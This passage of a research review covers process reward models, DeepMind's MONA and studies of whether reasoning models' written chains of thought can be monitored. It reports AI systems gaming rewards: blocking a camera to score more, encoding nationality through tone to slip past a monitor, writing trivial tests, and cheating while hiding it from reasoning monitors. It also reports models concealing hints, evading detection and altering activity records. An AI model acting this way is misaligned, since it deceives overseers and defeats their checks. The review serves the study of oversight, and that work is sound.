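*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that training still relied mostly on outcome reward models, though researchers had tried scoring steps in programming, robotics and agents as well as mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) still describes the research as concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right. It applies step scores to systems that search for documents before answering. In these systems, a step must be sound reasoning and also agree with the passages it relies on, much like a step in Elicit.

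*BioPRM* (2026) extends the method to protocols for biology experiments. Its model evaluates each step, classifies errors by type and separately evaluates the whole protocol. Checking steps is useful here too, even if nobody trains on the scores, because a scientist can fix a faulty step before starting the experiment.

Using the scores as the main reward in training remains risky. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back, at each step, the weakness that fixed rules had removed from outcome training. It proposes that a program check each step against a declared format. If a step should return a list of dates, for example, the program can reject a paragraph of text. The check is hard to fool and needs no human labels, but it can't show whether the dates are right.

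### One step ahead

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is closer to Ought's original idea than most work on process reward models. Farquhar and colleagues compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which chooses the first action to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the r's are the rewards for successive steps and γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later ones. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with the supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help later. An action can therefore earn credit for its later effects only if the supervisor sees their value beforehand.

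The simplest test, Camera Dropbox, is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want it to push in one box, which the camera should detect and then end the game. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. If pushing in one box takes 8 moves and blocking the camera to push in both takes 20 (invented numbers), the agent scores 0.92 the first way and 1.80 the second. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

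In this test, the researchers set the approval by calculating how well an honest agent would do from each position. When they added noise to the approval, a one-step agent became less reliable, but letting it plan a few steps ahead restored its performance. If it planned too far ahead, the cheating returned. The designer of a real system would have to find how far the agent can safely plan without knowing what the cheating looks like.

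### Nationality between the lines

A more realistic test used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to assess invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time.

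With ordinary training, the model soon avoided the monitor's penalties but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey the nationality through its tone. In one case, the applicant was a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the correct decision in the data was approval. The model described her debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the model warned in its new summary that her margin was extremely thin.

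The researchers swapped the nationality in every application to confirm that it caused the decisions. The ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. MONA training rewarded the rewrite only according to the monitor's rating, so the rewrite earned no extra reward for helping the later decision.

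A mistake in one run complicates this result. The researchers reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone, probably because it was already reluctant to mention it before training. So the experiment is good evidence that training for results can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

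The programming test gave the clearest case for accepting a lower score. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward than the ordinarily trained model, which wrote trivial tests, but its programs did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen. However, the researchers had first told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that it had room to improve, and they suspected that this affected learning in subtle ways. In a fourth test, two agents could collude at auctions. The agents never settled on collusion under ordinary training, so the test couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

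### What the supervisor may know

How much performance MONA loses depends on how well the supervisor foresees the results of each action. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, MONA performs at least as well as that expert, because it can choose better actions than the expert would have. But all the main tests contained a way to cheat that made ordinary training look bad, so they don't measure how much performance MONA would lose where the final reward is sound, as in mathematics with known answers.

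The tradeoff also depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a whole page of mathematical reasoning can be one step. MONA would hardly change R1-Zero's training, because the model writes one response and gets one reward. It constrains agents that act many times, and leaves the reasoning within each action unsupervised. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than a supervisor can judge accurately, which again raises Ought's question of how finely useful work can be divided.

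A supervisor might want to improve their foresight by looking at results. The researchers tried this in the loan test by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and using the result to approve or reject the rewrite. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. Math-Shepherd labels steps in much the same way, by letting a model finish the work and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA.

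Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to decide on approval, some safer than others. In the safest, the supervisor predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help. That excludes plans they could recognise as good but not carry out, so the researchers usually prefer a supervisor who judges how useful an action would be to the agent. The supervisor could also use a prediction market, but traders might notice the hint about nationality and correctly forecast a high score without mentioning the reason. If the supervisor watches the real outcome and rewards the action based on it, MONA's protection is lost entirely.

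*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from this range of options. It reproduces the two-box test and then turns to approval from a learned model, which a developer would probably need because an agent can take more actions than people can judge. But the two-box grid has only one obvious way to cheat, and an approval model for a language-model agent would have to judge actions whose consequences its developers may not understand.

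## 2022 to 2026: whether a model's written reasoning can be checked

MONA doesn't supervise a model's thinking within a single action, and in a reasoning model that thinking can run to thousands of words of ordinary language. Ought had wanted intermediate work that people could inspect, and by 2025 developers had more of it than anyone could read. But a single model produced this work in one long chain of thought rather than in separate calls, which makes it harder to know what the model left out.

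### Thinking out loud

In August 2022, four months after Ought's post on supervising process, Tamera Lanham proposed externalised reasoning oversight. A developer would have a language model write out its reasoning before answering, then search that reasoning for kinds of thinking that people don't approve of, such as planning to deceive someone. If it found any, the developer could block the answer or train the model to reason differently.

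Lanham knew this would work only if the reasoning was authentic, meaning roughly that the model couldn't do disapproved thinking outside its written reasoning. She wanted tests of authenticity first, then models that could pass them. One of her ideas was to build models with fewer layers. Each layer is a round of unseen computation, so a shallower model would have to do more of its thinking in writing.

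Stuhlmüller replied that this was close to Ought's own bet. He also wanted reasoning that was legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. But Lanham left open whether developers would train the whole chain of thought end to end, which Ought avoided doing. Ought also used separate steps to enforce what she planned to test for.

Suppose someone asks a model about eye surgery and mentions that their sister, a doctor, is all for it. If x is the whole request, c the chain of thought and M the model, then

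answer = M(x, c)

The sister's opinion is part of x, so it can affect the answer directly, whether or not c mentions it. With separate calls, the last step might receive only the results of two earlier ones:

answer = M(a₁, a₂)

Now her opinion can reach the answer only through a₁ or a₂, and a supervisor can read both. But the supervisor still can't see the computation within each call, and a text can convey more than its plain meaning. In the MONA experiments, for example, the tone of the loan summaries revealed an applicant's nationality.

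One reader of Lanham's proposal pointed out that a model could do enormous damage as a side effect of a large project without thinking about the people it harmed, so its reasoning would contain nothing to object to. Lanham answered that she was addressing only failures in which a model reasons in ways people would reject. Another reader thought that many decisions are easier to make than to explain, so a model that has to explain everything will fall behind one that doesn't.

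The same reader predicted that training a model on whether its conclusions were correct would make its reasoning drift from normal human language. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and found that its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance.

### Wayne Rooney and the eighteen

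In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested what a chain of thought can leave out. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added something to bias the answers. In one version the user suggested an answer, and in another the right option in every worked example was (A).

One of the tasks asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Given "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen", a model reasoned that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, so the sentence is plausible. When the bias favored the opposite answer, the model reasoned that "the eighteen" probably refers to a yard line in American football or to golf, and called the sentence implausible. The bias lowered accuracy across the tasks by as much as 36 percentage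 points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. A judge who knows football could reject the second explanation, but couldn't tell from it why the model had made the mistake.

Lanham, by then at Anthropic, and her colleagues published a set of tests in July 2023. They cut a model's reasoning short and inserted mistakes, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did that same month in their study of subquestions, and they also reworded the reasoning or replaced it with filler. Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Rewording did no harm, so the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in the phrasing, and filler gave no benefit, so it wasn't relying simply on the extra computing time. On most tasks, larger models' answers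 depended less on the reasoning.

A model can get a low figure without concealing anything. If it can answer the question without written reasoning, the reasoning is only an explanation added to an answer it would have given anyway.

### The professor's hint

These were ordinary language models that wrote out their reasoning when prompted to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first convincing results from training models to form their own chains of thought came in mid-2023. Models trained this way depend on their reasoning for much of their ability, so that reasoning might also have been a better record of how they reach an answer.

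Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The team included Jonathan Uesato, who had led DeepMind's comparison of training on reasoning steps with training on final answers. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. Hints included a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A), file metadata containing the answer, and a note saying that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system.

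If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then looked in the model's reasoning for a statement that it had used the hint, and adjusted the scores to account for switches that would have happened by chance.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the hint, all types | 25% | 39% |
| Acknowledged the hint, types that involve misconduct | 20% | 29% |
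| Average length of reasoning that acknowledged it | 1,439 tokens | 4,737 tokens |
| Average length of reasoning that did not | 2,064 tokens | 6,003 tokens |

The reasoning that left out the hint was longer, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Both models also acknowledged hints less often on harder questions, with relative drops of about 44% for Claude and 32% for R1. This is a problem for a supervisor, who needs the reasoning most when the question is too hard to check directly.

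Chen and colleagues also tried training Claude further on correct answers to hard problems. At first Claude acknowledged hints more often, perhaps because the training made its reasoning more useful, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to write down whatever helps it answer, but not everything that affected the answer. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flawed rewards on more than 99% of prompts, yet mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time in five of the six environments.

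The study is strong evidence that a model's reasoning can have problems that its chain of thought doesn't show. It is weaker evidence about whether supervisors could catch a model carrying out a complicated harmful plan. A model can use a professor's answer without working anything out, so it can easily omit that answer from its written reasoning, but it may be unable to follow a plan with 30 dependent steps without writing notes.

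### What happens when training penalises a thought

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A second model, used as a monitor, caught far more of the cheating by reading the first model's reasoning than by looking at its actions alone. The researchers also tested whether they could train the first model not to cheat by penalising the reasoning that the monitor flagged. Most of that reasoning disappeared, but much of the cheating continued.

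Some invented numbers show why. Suppose honest work on a task scores 0.6 points on average, because some attempts fail, and cheating always scores 1. If the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the written reasoning reveals cheating, revealed cheating scores 0.5, which is less than honest work, as the developer wanted. But cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal still scores 1. Doubling the penalty lowers the score for revealed cheating to 0 but doesn't change the score for unrevealed cheating.

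Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes similar findings from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not used for any released model, in which the reasoning had affected the reward. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If cheating itself rose by that much, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end, but the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning stayed hidden from the reward, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

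Supervisors could no longer rely on the chain of thought as a record of how the model chose its actions, much as Ought had predicted for the parts of any system tuned for its final result. The model was rewarded as long as its reasoning led to passing tests and contained nothing objectionable, and a false record could meet both conditions.

But Baker's result also counts against part of Ought's programme, because the penalty was a form of supervising the reasoning. It made the written reasoning a less reliable record, since the model still earned its main reward from results. Ought's stricter rule, that no part of a system should be trained on the final result, would remove the incentive to cheat on the tests, but also the reward that gave reasoning models much of their ability.

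Developers have sometimes applied this kind of pressure by accident. OpenAI disclosed that during some training of its recent models, the models that assigned rewards could see the chains of thought, and it analyzed whether this had reduced monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and added that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models.

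*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists further ways that training pressure can affect a model's written reasoning. The same model writes the chain of thought and the answer, so what it learns from having its answers graded can carry over to the chain of thought, even if nobody grades that. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward therefore helps, but can't guarantee that training won't change it.

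### Good luck that developers could lose

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and more than 40 other researchers, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, published a joint position on monitoring models' written reasoning. They called models that think in human language a unique opportunity for safety, because people can read the models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. They accepted that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods.

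Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why checking a model's written reasoning might work. Some tasks are so long that a model has to write down intermediate results. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The second reason is less dependable because training can change this habit. Both reasons might not apply to a new kind of model that keeps its working memory in numbers instead of words. The researchers therefore asked developers to measure how easy their models were to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and which version to release.

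Lanham had hoped for written reasoning so complete that nothing important could happen outside it. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues asked instead whether an observer can learn what they need to know about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. They argued that for most practical purposes this doesn't require strict faithfulness. An accountant's notes may omit why she opened a particular file and still show that she moved the money. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which summarises the work, reports that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

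That standard is easier to meet, but it requires someone to know what to look for. Ought had wanted people to judge whether an argument was sound, for example whether a model weighed the evidence on a drug fairly. A monitor that reliably detects theft may not help people make that judgment.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. If an earlier condition fails, for instance because the model never writes down the relevant thinking, a better monitor won't fix the problem.

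### Forty minutes of mathematics with nothing written down

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following users' instructions about what their chains of thought should contain. This was good news, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to shape it to mislead a reader. In two families of open-weight models, this control improved somewhat with size but fell quickly with further training and longer thinking.

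But researchers had only recently begun measuring this. Cheng noted in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any newer model, and that nobody had known because the test didn't exist when Google released the model.

In September, a debate began over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, who was warning against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, had signed the 2025 position paper. OpenAI reported in its documentation that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

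Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes by studying how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. The ability to do without written reasoning improved with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the version trained only to predict text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens that actually come next, and is 1 divided by the kind of score Ought had used to pick out relevant paragraphs for Elicit. A model that gives each of those tokens a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. A plausible reason for the link is that human writing skips steps, so a model predicting the answer to a worked solution that leaves out the arithmetic has to do the arithmetic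 without writing it out.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning, which partly reverses the reassuring result from March. They called both measures imperfect, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may do so anyway. Still, they expected models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link with perplexity and urged every leading lab to publish its own figures. If the link holds, developers can't protect written reasoning just by being careful about rewards, because a model that gets better at predicting text also has less need to write its reasoning down.

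The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, had expected something like this. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how oversight of AI systems might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had test results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

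One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the best earlier model solved problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty and may not apply to subjects other than mathematics.

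On problems of this kind, a single call to Astra can do more without writing out any reasoning than a person could in the 15 minutes Stuhlmüller allowed per page in Ought's first design. Splitting the work into separate calls still controls what each call receives, but it no longer guarantees that each call does only a little reasoning. Astra is also reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. This adds unseen computation, whereas Lanham suggested using fewer layers.

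The institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. Recent models also evaded detection more often than earlier ones in simulated tests with safeguards switched off, where the monitor had access only to their actions. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, which makes its good behaviour in that test harder to interpret.

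OpenAI, however, reported that when some of its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, their reasoning remained transparent. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Developers may be able to reverse some of it deliberately. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. If x is the question, c the reasoning and y the output, the information that the reasoning adds is

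log₂ [p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]

If the output has a probability of 25% given the question alone and 100% given the question and the reasoning, the reasoning adds two bits. The method needs no monitor in training, so it avoids the direct pressure in Baker's experiment. Bakker and Anwar used it on three test models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, and monitoring improved in all three. It also made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses from models without this problem. But the measure alone can't show that reasoning is complete, because a chain of thought that merely stated the answer in its first line would also add two bits.
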